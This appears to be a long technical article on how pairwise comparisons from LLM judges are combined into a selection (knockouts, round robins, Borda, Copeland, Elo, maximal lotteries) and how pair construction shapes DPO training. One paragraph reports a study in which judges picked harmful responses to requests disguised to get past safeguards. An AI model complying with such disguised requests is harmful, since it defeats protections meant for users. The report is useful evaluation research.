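|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A and C | C |
| A–C and B–D | C and B | B |
| A–D and B–C | A and B | A |

Double elimination, in which a response leaves only after its second defeat, doesn't help here because all three brackets produce the same winners as before. In the first bracket, A loses to C, beats B, and then loses to C again in the final. Double elimination takes six matches, as many as comparing every pair, but some are repeats.

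*Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) uses a knockout because ranking responses by their average win rate would require comparing every pair. But a knockout can select a different response than the average would. In the example, B has the highest average win rate, at 77%, but two of the three brackets eliminate it.

### Why the winner always comes from the top cycle

Every member of the top cycle beats every outsider, so only a member can eliminate another member, and the last remaining member can't be eliminated. A scan, a knockout and double elimination must therefore all end with a member of the top cycle. If one response beats all the others, it is the only member, and all three procedures select it.

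The proof assumes no ties and a fixed verdict for each pair. It doesn't show which member wins. In a scan, any member can win, given a suitable order.

To see this, suppose that the top cycle has more than one member. There is then a loop that passes through every member once, with each response beating the next. One can build it by starting with any smaller loop of members and adding the missing ones:

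- If a missing response beats some responses on the loop and loses to others, then somewhere on the loop a response that beats it comes just before one that it beats. The missing response fits between them.
- Otherwise, every missing response either beats the whole loop or loses to the whole loop. Arrows lead from any member to any other, so some response q that loses to the loop must beat some response p that beats the loop. The pair q, p then fits between any two neighbours.

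Any member can win if the list starts with the outsiders and then goes backwards round the loop, ending with the intended winner. Each member beats the response before it, so each becomes champion in turn and the intended winner finishes as champion.

A scan can therefore select a weak response. Suppose the judge preferred D to A, with the other verdicts unchanged. D would still lose to B and C, but all four responses would now be in the top cycle. If the scan takes the responses in the order C, B, A, D, the champion is B, then A, then D. The scan selects D even though it beats only A, and C beats both A and D.

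A knockout is stricter because its winner needs a victory in every round. That takes three wins with eight responses and two with four, so D couldn't win. A response needs fewer wins if it gets a bye, which lets it skip a round when the responses can't all be paired.

In the original example, shuffling gives A, B and C each a one-in-three chance of selection under both procedures. The version of the maximal lottery that ignores the strength of preferences gives the same probabilities. The selected response has an average Borda score of 58%, well below B's 77%.

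### Comparing every pair

A round robin compares every pair of responses once. Counting each response's wins is the Copeland rule, which leaves A, B and C tied. Averaging the judge's probabilities for each response is the Borda rule, which selects B.

Jiang and colleagues tested both approaches in 2023, alongside their scan. Their MaxWins method counts a response's wins across both presentation orders, so it is a version of the Copeland rule. MaxLogits, which adds up the judge's confidence in each comparison, worked best in their experiments, and they made it the default. It needs n(n − 1) calls, or 110 for the 11 responses in their test set, compared with 20 for the scan.

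MaxLogits resembles the Borda rule but gives more weight to extreme verdicts, because confidence has no upper limit. If the judge's confidence is the logarithm of the odds, a 90% preference counts for 2.2 and a 99.9% preference for 6.9, compared with 0.90 and 0.999 under the Borda rule. The two methods agree in the example, where the MaxLogits totals are 4.9 for B, 0.2 for A, −0.9 for C and −4.2 for D. But if the judge is overconfident, a single comparison could decide the MaxLogits result.

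Other developers fit the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons and keep the response with the highest score. This sounds like another rule, but when every pair has met equally often it produces the same order as counting wins. The best-fitting scores $\beta$ satisfy

$$w_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

where $w_i$ is the number of comparisons that response $i$ won. The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model predicts, and it is larger for responses with higher scores. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score. Xu and colleagues use the judge's probabilities instead of whole wins, in which case the same argument leads to the Borda order. A Bradley-Terry fit can differ from both rules when some pairs haven't met, because it takes into account how strong each response's opponents were.

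Elo ratings, which come from chess, can depend on the order of the matches. After each match, a response's rating $v$ changes by

$$\Delta v = K(S - E)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, and $K$ controls the size of the change. Suppose that A, B and C all start at 1,000 and $K$ is 32. If A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A, the final ratings are 998.5 for A, 1,000.7 for B and 1,000.8 for C. Starting with a different match would put a different response on top. The problem disappears if the developer calculates every change from the same starting ratings, since Elo then just counts wins.

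### Fixed anchors and Swiss pairing

A developer can also compare every response with one fixed response, the anchor, and keep the one with the highest probability of beating it. In the example, this method selects C when the anchor is A, A when the anchor is B, and B when the anchor is D. If the judge gives only a letter, comparisons with D can't separate A, B and C, since all three beat it.

Unlike a scan or a knockout, comparing responses with an anchor can select one outside the top cycle. If a fifth answer, E, lost to A, B and C but beat D with 97% probability, it would win with D as the anchor, because B beats D with only 95% probability. This method selects the response most likely to beat D, which may not be the best response.

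The same weakness affects leaderboards. Xu and colleagues found that the order of 20 language models changed depending on which model was the anchor. Replacing the anchor with a round robin and a Bradley-Terry fit raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

Swiss pairing eliminates no responses. Each round matches responses with similar records, and the response with the best record at the end wins. There are usually log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so eight responses require three rounds of four matches.

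When used to select one response, Swiss pairing is a knockout with extra matches. The four first-round winners play each other, the two still unbeaten meet in the third round, and the winner is selected. The other five matches affect only the lower places. Swiss pairing is therefore more useful for ranking than for best-of-n, unless it runs for more rounds.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared ranking methods on 100 simulated items with hidden quality scores and noisy comparisons. They measured how closely each method's estimates matched the hidden scores. Their best method, which chooses the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A repeated round robin needed more than 15,000 to clearly beat it. Because the items have a true order, the advantage comes entirely from handling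 noise better. The test also measures accuracy across all 100 items, whereas best-of-n only needs to find the top one.

### What happens when the judge makes random errors

Suppose that the best response wins each match with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In a knockout with eight responses it needs three wins, so it survives with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%. In a scan, the number of wins it needs depends on its place in the list. The last response needs one win, but the first needs seven. If all places are equally likely, the chance that the best response survives is

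$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(p^{\,n-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} p^{\,k}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the chance of winning one match. The two procedures use the same number of comparisons, but the scan does worse, and the gap grows with the number of responses.

| Responses | Best response survives a knockout | Best response survives a scan |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73% | 65% |
| 16 | 66% | 46% |
| 32 | 59% | 27% |

For eight responses, a round robin uses four times as many comparisons as either, but whether it does much better depends on the competing responses. If the responses have a fixed order from best to worst and the judge reverses each verdict with probability 0.1, counting wins selects the best response only about 71% of the time, with ties broken at random. The second-best response wins nearly as many comparisons as the best, so one or two errors can bring it into a tie or put it ahead.

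The result is different if one response is correct and the other seven are equally wrong. If the correct response wins each match with probability 0.9 and the wrong ones split their matches evenly, counting wins selects it more than 80% of the time. The wrong responses take wins from each other, so the correct one can usually lose a match and finish with the most wins. A knockout still selects it only 73% of the time.

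Repeating each match in a knockout can be a better use of extra calls. If the judge's errors are independent, taking the majority of three calls raises the best response's chance of winning a match from 90% to 97.2%, and its chance of winning an eight-response knockout to 92%. This takes 21 calls, compared with 28 for a round robin.

Random verdicts also change how often each member of a cycle wins. Suppose each probability in the four-response example is the chance that a single call to the judge favours that response. With a random bracket, B then wins 56% of the time, A 27%, C 13% and D 4%. B does better than its one-in-three chance with fixed verdicts because its wins by wide margins are rarely reversed, while its narrow loss to A often is. The noise brings the knockout closer to the Borda rule, but the knockout now sometimes selects D, which is outside the top cycle.

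### Experiments on selecting answers

*Reward Reasoning Model* includes one of the few direct comparisons of a knockout and a round robin. Another model wrote eight solutions to each question from MATH, a set of competition problems, and the judge selected one. The round robin used Elo ratings. The researchers ran each procedure once with a single call per pair and once with the majority verdict of eight calls per pair. The table gives the percentage of correct selections for two sizes of judge, and the number of calls per question, assuming the round robin compares every pair.

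| Procedure | Calls | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one call per pair | 7 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Round robin, one call per pair | 28 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Knockout, eight calls per pair | 56 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| Round robin, eight calls per pair | 224 | 88.8 | 90.5 |

Choosing the most common answer, with no judge, scored 86.8%. A perfect selector would have scored 91.7%, because the remaining questions had no correct solution among the eight. A judge could therefore improve on the most common answer by only 4.9 points at most. The round robin beat the knockout by at most 0.3 points, and the table has no error bars, so even the direction of such small differences is uncertain.

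Guan and Du found a larger difference on a harder task. They gave a model the moves of a chess game without the destination of the last move, and asked for a legal destination. For each of 300 games, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote eight answers, and smaller models from the same developers judged them. Each match took ten calls because five aspect judges each saw the two answers in both orders. The table shows the percentage of legal moves.

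| Procedure | Matches | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer, no selection | 0 | 57.33 | 96.00 |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.00 | 98.67 |
| Swiss pairing | 12 | 70.33 | 98.00 |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 72.33 | 99.00 |
| Round robin, counting wins | 28 | 75.67 | Not tested |

For GPT-5.2, at least one of the eight answers was a legal move in 80% of the games, so no selector could exceed 80%. In games where a legal move was available, the knockout missed it 30 times and the round robin only 13 times, though the round robin used 280 calls per game instead of 70. These results suggest that Guan and Du are wrong to conclude that the knockout captures most of the available information and that the choice of rule barely matters.

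With five random brackets per game, the knockout's score ranged from 68.67% to 71.33%, which indicates how much of the difference between rules could be luck. The Swiss result falls inside this range, as expected, because Swiss selects its winner in the same way. Double elimination is slightly above the range, and the round robin is more than four points above it.

They also tried random brackets on the other tasks. For GPT-5.2's answers to 93 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the score ranged from 36.56% to 40.86%, a difference of four problems. This 4.30-point difference is small, but it is larger than the knockout's reported lead of 3.23 points over a method that uses the same judges to approve each answer separately. The bracket can also change which answers are selected without changing the score. Two brackets may fail on the same number of problems but not the same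 ones, or they may select different correct answers to a problem when several of the eight are correct.

Guan and Du also tried three formats on suggesting chess moves, a task with no single correct answer. A chess program rated the moves. No format was consistently best. The knockout scored highest for GPT-5.2, and double elimination scored highest for Gemini.

The judging criteria seem to matter at least as much as the tournament format. When the researchers replaced the five aspects with five calls that asked only which answer was better, the knockout's score on legal moves fell from 70.00% to 61.67% for GPT-5.2. This 8.3-point drop is larger than the 5.7-point gain from the round robin.

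*WATERFALL* (2026) compares selection formats in a different setting, a system that evolves reward formulas for training agents and uses a model to judge the candidates. At one checkpoint, the round robin and Swiss pairing selected the same candidate, while a king-of-the-hill format, in which challengers face a reigning champion, selected another. At a later checkpoint, Swiss pairing and the round robin agreed on the top three. Two checkpoints are little evidence, but the result fits the calculation above, in which a scan is the procedure most vulnerable to errors.

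A knockout can also be used to grade answers. Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, had judges score both answers in every match and averaged each answer's scores over the tournament. The average correlation with human grades across exam answers and translations was 0.475, up from 0.405 when the judge graded each answer alone. But for the largest judge on translations, it fell from 0.397 to 0.268. The winner of such a knockout may not have the highest average score, so selecting by average score is a different rule from selecting the winner.

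### Do cycles or noise explain the differences?

When one response beats all the others, a knockout and a round robin both select it. If they use the same verdicts and there are no ties, they can therefore select different responses only when the leading responses form a cycle. The round robin got 17 more games right, which suggests that such cycles occurred or that the judges' verdicts changed when a pair was repeated.

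Random errors could easily produce that many cycles. In the earlier noise model, a judge that reverses 5% of its verdicts leaves about a quarter of sets of eight without a Condorcet winner. The judges in the chess test were less reliable, preferring a legal move to an illegal one 87.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, a lone legal move among eight answers would win a knockout only 68% of the time, even if the judges had no real cyclic preferences.

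The results on MATH also suggest that the round robin's lead over the knockout comes from random errors rather than stable cyclic preferences. Taking the majority of eight calls reduced the lead from 0.3 points to 0.1 with both judges. Extra calls remove random errors but not stable cyclic preferences, so a lead caused by those preferences should have persisted. The differences are so small that this is only weak evidence.

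Guan and Du also measured how often a judge's three pairwise verdicts on three answers were transitive when it considered only one aspect. The figure ranged from 89.2% to 97.5%, depending on the judge and the aspect. Conflicts between aspects can't explain the intransitive triples, although an aspect such as "general correctness" is broad enough to contain conflicts. Some of the inconsistency may come from the procedure, which picks a response at random when the two presentation orders give different verdicts. The paper doesn't explain how it counts abstentions, and that choice can change such figures a lot.

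No selection rule can correct an error that the judge makes consistently. Srivastava and colleagues tested their scan on harmful requests, some of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Their best judge selected a harmful response for 32.2% of these requests when it had two candidates and for 39.4% when it had 32. Random errors would only pull the selection towards an average response, so they can't explain why adding candidates made the results worse. The judge probably tends to prefer responses that comply with the request, and a larger set is more likely to contain one.

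## What does the choice of chosen and rejected responses teach?

Preference training makes a response more likely when it appears in the data more often as chosen than as rejected. A selection rule therefore affects the trained model by changing these frequencies, even when no ranking is consistent with the judge's comparisons. Under ideal conditions, the trained model reproduces the rule's choices exactly, but real training data rarely meet those conditions.

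### Ways to build a pair

Many developers pair the best candidate with the worst. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which presents a Japanese model, describes sampling four responses to each prompt, scoring them with another model and pairing the highest with the lowest. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also uses four candidates, and *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which presents a Russian model, uses 16. All three give each response a score, so candidates can tie but can't form a cycle.

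A second scheme pairs the best candidate with a random one. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) attribute this scheme to the UltraFeedback dataset, whose developers paired the best of four responses with one of the other three. *TUR-DPO* (2026) instead rejects the candidate whose probability under the reference policy is closest to the best candidate's.

The third option is to train on every compared pair. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes it as common practice to label either one pair or all pairs for each prompt.

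These schemes treat a cycle differently. In the four-response example, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. The Borda rule ranks B first and D last, which gives the following pairs:

| Scheme | Training pairs | Conflict with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | B over D | None |
| Best against random | B over A, C or D, equally often | B over A |
| All pairs | A over B, B over C, C over A, and each of them over D | None, but no ranking fits all six |

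Pairing the best response with the worst hides the cycle, because the pair B over D doesn't show that A beats B. The judge agrees with this pair, but the same rule can produce pairs that contradict the judge. If the set contained only A, B and C, the Kemeny order would be B, C, A, and the training pair would be B over A, the reverse of the judge's verdict. Pairing the best response with a random one contradicts the judge a third of the time, whichever of A, B and C is chosen as best, because each loses to one of its three possible partners. Training on all pairs keeps the contradiction in the data, and how it is resolved depends on the training objective.

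*T-pro 2.0* uses a fourth scheme to train its reward model. It runs knockout tournaments and then adds the results that transitivity implies. If A beats B in the first round and C beats A in the final, it adds C over B without asking the judge. In the example, however, the judge prefers B to C with 90% probability. Each of the three possible brackets adds one such pair, and each added pair reverses the judge's preference.

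### The reward that the pairs imply

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, studied what a Bradley-Terry model learns from chosen/rejected pairs. For a given prompt, let $p_+(y)$ be the share of pairs in which response $y$ is chosen, and $p_-(y)$ the share in which it is rejected. If the developer draws the chosen and rejected responses independently, then among the pairs that contain both $y$ and $y'$, the share with $y$ chosen is

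$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y)\,p_-(y') + p_+(y')\,p_-(y)} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. The learned reward is the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response is chosen and how often it is rejected. A response chosen 40% of the time and rejected 10% of the time gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.4. The derivation uses only frequencies and doesn't assume that any response is better than another.

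In their paper on best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues apply this result to candidates with a hidden true score and no ties. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Response $y$ is the best of $N$ samples if none of them scores higher than $y$ and at least one is $y$ itself. Its chances of being the best and the worst are therefore

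$$P_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N, \qquad P_{\text{worst}}(y) = \big(1-F^-(y)\big)^N - \big(1-F(y)\big)^N$$

If the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same model, the learned reward is $\log(P_{\text{best}}/P_{\text{base}})$, where $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the chance of sampling $y$ once. If the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of $N$ samples, the reward is $\log(P_{\text{best}}/P_{\text{worst}})$. The table gives the results for a model that writes each of four responses equally often.

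| True rank | Chosen, N = 2 | Reward against a fresh sample, N = 2 | Chosen, N = 4 | Reward against a fresh sample, N = 4 | Reward against a separate worst, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 0.56 | 68% | 1.01 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.22 | 25% | 0.02 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 19% | −0.29 | 6% | −1.45 | −1.47 |
| 4 | 6% | −1.39 | 0.4% | −4.16 | −5.16 |

Pukdee and colleagues prove that both rewards always preserve the true ranking. But the gaps between rewards depend only on N and on how often the model generates each response, so they are the same whether the first response is far better than the second or only slightly better.

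In practice, developers take the chosen and rejected responses from the same candidate set, so the two responses aren't independent. The better of any two responses is then always the chosen one. The loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards widens, so no finite rewards minimize it unless the developer limits the size of the rewards.

With such a limit, the learned reward gaps approach those of the independent case as N grows. The average squared difference is at most $c/(N-1)$ for best against random and $c\,\rho^N$ for best against worst, where $c$ and $\rho < 1$ are constants.

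The second bound shrinks much faster because the two cases differ only when an independently drawn rejected response beats the chosen one. If no two samples are the same, a new response beats the best of four 20% of the time. The worst of a separate set of four beats it only if all four beat every response in the first set, which happens 1 time in 70.

### The trade-off as N grows

A larger candidate set widens the gaps between rewards. For a fresh rejected response, the gap between $y$ and $y'$ is

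$$N \log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \text{a bounded term}$$

A wider gap makes an estimation error less likely to reverse the order of two responses. The gap grows faster when the model often writes responses that fall between $y$ and $y'$ in quality.

However, a larger N also concentrates the data on fewer comparisons. When N is very large, nearly every pair compares the best response with another response, or with the worst one if the developer pairs best with worst. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as a measure of how well the data cover the comparisons that matter, and show that it can shrink exponentially with N. The data then contain little information about how to order middling responses.

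They therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, a reward model trained with N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than one trained with N = 8. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. A larger N never did worse on those prompts, so the evidence that it can reduce accuracy comes mainly from the simulation.

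With a pairwise judge, a large $N$ also requires more comparisons than the advice implies. Finding the best of $N$ responses in a knockout takes $N - 1$ comparisons. The paper gives $\log_2 N$, which is the number of rounds.

### What pairs from a cyclic judge teach

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses are independent:

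$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is the formula given earlier for the best policy near the reference policy, with $\log(p_+/p_-)$ as the reward. Pan and colleagues point out that if β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, $p_-$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the two cancel, and the trained policy writes each response exactly as often as it appears among the chosen responses.

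The extension to a judge with cycles is an inference from these theorems, not a published result. Neither formula requires a true ranking. A cycle affects the trained policy only by changing how often the aggregation rule selects each response, so the policy learns the rule's selection distribution.

Suppose that the reference policy writes A, B, C and D equally often, that each candidate set contains one of each, and that each rejected response is a fresh sample from the reference policy. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, DPO would produce the following policies:

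| Rule for the chosen response | Trained policy, β = 1 | Trained policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random knockout, fixed verdicts | A, B and C one third each | A, B and C one third each |
| Random knockout, verdicts that vary between calls | B 56%, A 27%, C 13%, D 4% | B over 99.9% |
| Borda | B 100% | B 100% |
| Maximal lottery | A 73%, B 18%, C 9% | A over 99.9% |

The judge's preferences are the same in every row, but the rule determines whether the policy mostly writes A, always writes B, or divides its answers equally among three responses.

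The last column matters because Pan and colleagues report that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, so a response that is selected only modestly more often than the others becomes almost certain to be written. Here the policy almost always writes A, which loses to C, so it no longer has the randomness that keeps the maximal lottery from being beaten. To preserve the lottery, a developer would need a β close to 1.

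Pan and colleagues provide some indirect experimental evidence that the policy copies the chosen responses. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the chosen responses. In their DPO setup, the chosen responses were fixed and the rejected ones came from the model in training. On UltraFeedback prompts, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and fine-tuning scored 35.8, up from 12.7 before training. On a second dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. *FinTrace* (2026) uses a similar setup for financial tasks, with a reference solution as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one.

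### Where the argument breaks down

The first problem is that the two responses in a pair usually come from the same candidate set. This doesn't always matter. In the example, if the maximal lottery picks the chosen response and the rejected one is random, A is chosen over B four times as often as B is chosen over A. Their selection frequencies, 73% and 18%, have the same ratio, so a fresh sample would give the same result.

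Under best against worst, by contrast, D is always the rejected response, and no pair compares A, B and C with each other. Any policy that never writes D therefore fits the data perfectly, and how it divides its answers among A, B and C depends on the details of training.

Real candidate sets also vary, and a response's chance of selection depends on which others are in the set. With sets of two, all the rules keep the preferred response. If single calls to the judge decide, B is chosen only 35% of the time in the example. Pukdee and colleagues prove in their first paper that when the resulting pairs don't fit any set of scores, the Bradley-Terry model finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often.

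Finite data are another problem. *T-pro 2.0* trains on one pair for each of 100,000 instructions, so each instruction provides a single draw from the rule's selection distribution. A model that fitted each instruction separately would learn to write only the response that happened to be chosen. To learn shares such as 73%, 18% and 9%, a model must treat many instructions as similar.

More pairs per prompt may not help much. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), 325 pairs from 65 sonnet prompts did not improve on fine-tuning alone, while a set of 65 pairs raised a text-overlap score by 0.28 points. The differences are tiny, and the models were small.

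The choice of pairs matters more when data are limited. Han and colleagues prove that, after DPO on $n$ labelled pairs, the gap between the trained policy and the best one is at most

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\text{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

for a constant $C$, once $n$ is large enough. The matrix $I$ describes how strongly the policy responds to each change in its parameters, and $\Sigma_D$ describes how much the selected pairs reveal about each change. The symbol † denotes a generalised inverse, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The gap is therefore large when the pairs reveal little about changes that strongly affect the policy. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no training method can avoid this cost. But the theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't cover a cyclic judge.

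The outcome is harder to predict when the policy generalises across prompts. If A is an accurate answer, B a clear one and C a short one, and the same cycle occurs on thousands of prompts, the policy can learn how often the rule selects each kind. If no recognisable feature consistently separates the selected member from the others in its cycle, the choices within cycles mostly act as noise, and the policy learns whatever the chosen responses share, such as being better than D.

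Different rules also often build the same pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) observes that DPO trains only on the chosen/rejected pairs, so two selection methods that build the same pairs give the same training objective. A developer can therefore count how many pairs two rules share before training. The Copeland and Kemeny rules, for example, always put a Condorcet winner first and a response that loses to all others last. If the judge randomly reverses 5% of its verdicts, rules with this property build the same best-against-worst pair for at least 81% of four-candidate sets and 47% of eight-candidate sets.

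### Does the rejected response matter as much as the chosen one?

A cycle at the top of the ranking makes it unclear which response to choose, while one at the bottom makes it unclear which to reject. Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that uncertainty about the chosen response is worse. They used a reward model to sort responses to UltraFeedback prompts into five quality levels, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of chosen and rejected levels. When the worst response was always rejected, raising the quality of the chosen response increased the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected response while always choosing the best one moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5.

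The formula for the trained policy helps explain this result. If a response is almost never chosen, its ratio is already close to zero, so further rejections have little effect. But if the chosen and rejected responses are too similar, the ratios are all close to 1, so the policy has little to learn.

Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs of similar responses were poor training data. They drew candidates from 30 language models and trained one 8-billion-parameter model on each kind of pair. The table shows the average gain on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat.

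| Training pair | Responses judged per prompt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Large model over small model, without a judge | 0 | 13.7 |
| Best against worst | 30 | 11.1 |
| Two random responses | 2 | 4.6 |
| Best against random | 4 | 3.6 |
| Two responses that both look strong | 2 | 1.6–2.3 |

The best-against-worst scheme had 30 candidates to choose from, so its chosen responses were probably better as well as further from the rejected ones. The comparison can't separate these two effects. Most of the scheme's gain came from the chat benchmark, while instruction following became slightly worse.

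The last row matters most for cycles, which tend to occur among closely matched responses. Pairing two members of a cycle gives the policy a weak signal whose direction may be arbitrary. Pairing one member with a clearly worse response avoids that comparison, though the developer still has to decide which member to use as the chosen response.

### Dropping prompts with cycles or narrow margins

Some developers discard doubtful pairs. *CantoneseLLM v2* keeps a pair only if the two scores differ by at least 1.0. *BEACON* (2025) drops a prompt if all its candidates have the same score, and *FinTrace* drops ties and cases where the model's attempt beat the reference solution. *TUR-DPO* keeps ties and uncertain pairs but gives them less weight. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses two reward models to decide which pairs to keep and which to reverse.

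Filtering out pairs with narrow margins doesn't reliably remove cycles. In the example, the judge prefers B to D with 95% probability, so this pair would pass almost any such filter, even though B belongs to a cycle. A more direct test is to check that the judge preferred the chosen response to the rejected one when it compared them head-to-head. This requires no extra calls if the judge has already compared every pair, and it would catch the reversed pairs that can result from pairing the best response with the worst when the whole set is a cycle.

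The margin also has to be reliable. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared two ways of judging six candidate responses in each of 300 situations. One scored each response separately, and the other compared each response with a reference response in both orders. After filters that included a minimum margin, a second judge agreed with 87–90% of the pairs built from comparisons, but with only 47–53% of those built from separate scores, about the rate expected by chance. Separate scores for overall quality were more reliable, so the problem may be limited to certain criteria.

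Dropping every prompt with a cycle would discard few prompts when each has four responses, given the 5–9% rate that Liu and colleagues found, but probably a much larger share when each has eight. A developer could instead keep any prompt with a Condorcet winner and draw the rejected response from the rest of the set, since the winner beats every other response in the judge's comparisons. This would discard fewer prompts, because many cycles occur among lower-ranked responses.

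There seems to be no direct evidence on whether such filtering improves a policy. In *ELSPR*, removing conflicting verdicts from the training data made the judges more consistent, but the study did not train the models they evaluate. Filtering could also do harm, because cycles may be most common on prompts where good answers must trade off qualities such as accuracy and brevity. A policy trained without those prompts would have to learn the trade-off from other examples.

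Filters also change the selection frequencies, so the policy can learn the filter's criteria along with the judge's preferences. *CantoneseLLM v2* requires the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and moves to the next-best candidate if it doesn't. The training data therefore favour longer answers whatever the judge prefers. To limit this kind of bias, LLM-jp-4 dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

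## What do the training objectives make of conflicting comparisons?

When a developer trains on every comparison in a candidate set, the training objective acts as a voting rule. A Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda score if it is fitted to the judge's probabilities, and by Copeland score if it is fitted only to the judge's verdicts. Both results also hold for DPO, while Nash learning approaches the maximal lottery. In the four-response example, training on probabilities favours B, training on verdicts alone ties A, B and C, and Nash learning favours A.

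### Why a Bradley-Terry fit ranks by Borda score

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for an idealised case. The developer knows the probability of every preference on one prompt, compares all pairs equally often, and may give each response any score $r$. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model then means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \ne z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

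where the sum includes each pair in both orders. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, so raising $r(y)$ slightly changes the loss from the pair $y, z$ at the rate $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)$. At the minimum, these rates add up to zero for each response:

$$\sum_{z \ne y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \ne y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

This is the condition given earlier for a round robin, with the response's Borda sum in place of its wins. The right side is larger for responses with higher scores, so a response with a higher Borda sum must have a higher score. The identity goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating the results of tournaments.

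The proof doesn't assume that the preferences are transitive or fit the Bradley-Terry model. In the four-response example, the scores are about 0 for A, 0.87 for B, −0.16 for C and −0.92 for D. These scores predict the judge's preferences poorly.

| Preference | Judge | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 29% |
| B over C | 90% | 74% |
| C over A | 60% | 46% |
| A over D | 60% | 71% |
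| B over D | 95% | 86% |
| C over D | 70% | 68% |

The fitted order is B, A, C, D, which contradicts two of the three judgments in the cycle. The Kemeny order contradicts only one. The fit ranks A above C, even though C beats A, because A has a higher Borda sum.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that cycles set a minimum loss for any scalar reward, which more data or a larger model can't reduce. Their example is a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. To fit these preferences, a scalar reward would need three score gaps of log 2, but the gaps around any loop must add up to zero. The best scalar reward therefore scores all three responses equally and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is about 0.057 higher per comparison than that of a model that predicts the true probabilities.

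The same paper shows that a coarse reward model can hide a cycle. If the model's internal features don't distinguish two of the responses, it treats them as the same response, which removes the cycle but loses the information about how they differ. Richer features reduce that loss but expose more cycles. In tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest for an intermediate number of features.

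### What changes when the labels are bare verdicts

Developers often reduce several labels for a pair to the majority's choice before training, and a judge that outputs one letter gives them only a single choice. In both cases, each probability in the equation above is 0 or 1, and the Borda sum becomes a count of wins. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then ranks responses by the Copeland rule.

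Taking a majority vote looks like harmless cleaning, but it can reverse the result. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* has an example with five people and three colours:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |
| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |

Three of the five people put blue first, so blue is the Condorcet winner. But if each person gives a colour one point for every colour ranked below it, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins because everybody puts it first or second, whereas two people put blue last. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. If each comparison is instead labelled by majority vote, blue wins both of its comparisons and comes first.

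There is a case for either colour. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses, and report the usual criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. A majority supports blue, but 40% of the group rank it last. A developer who decides whether to vote on labels before training is choosing between these outcomes, perhaps without realising it.

### DPO and IPO as voting rules

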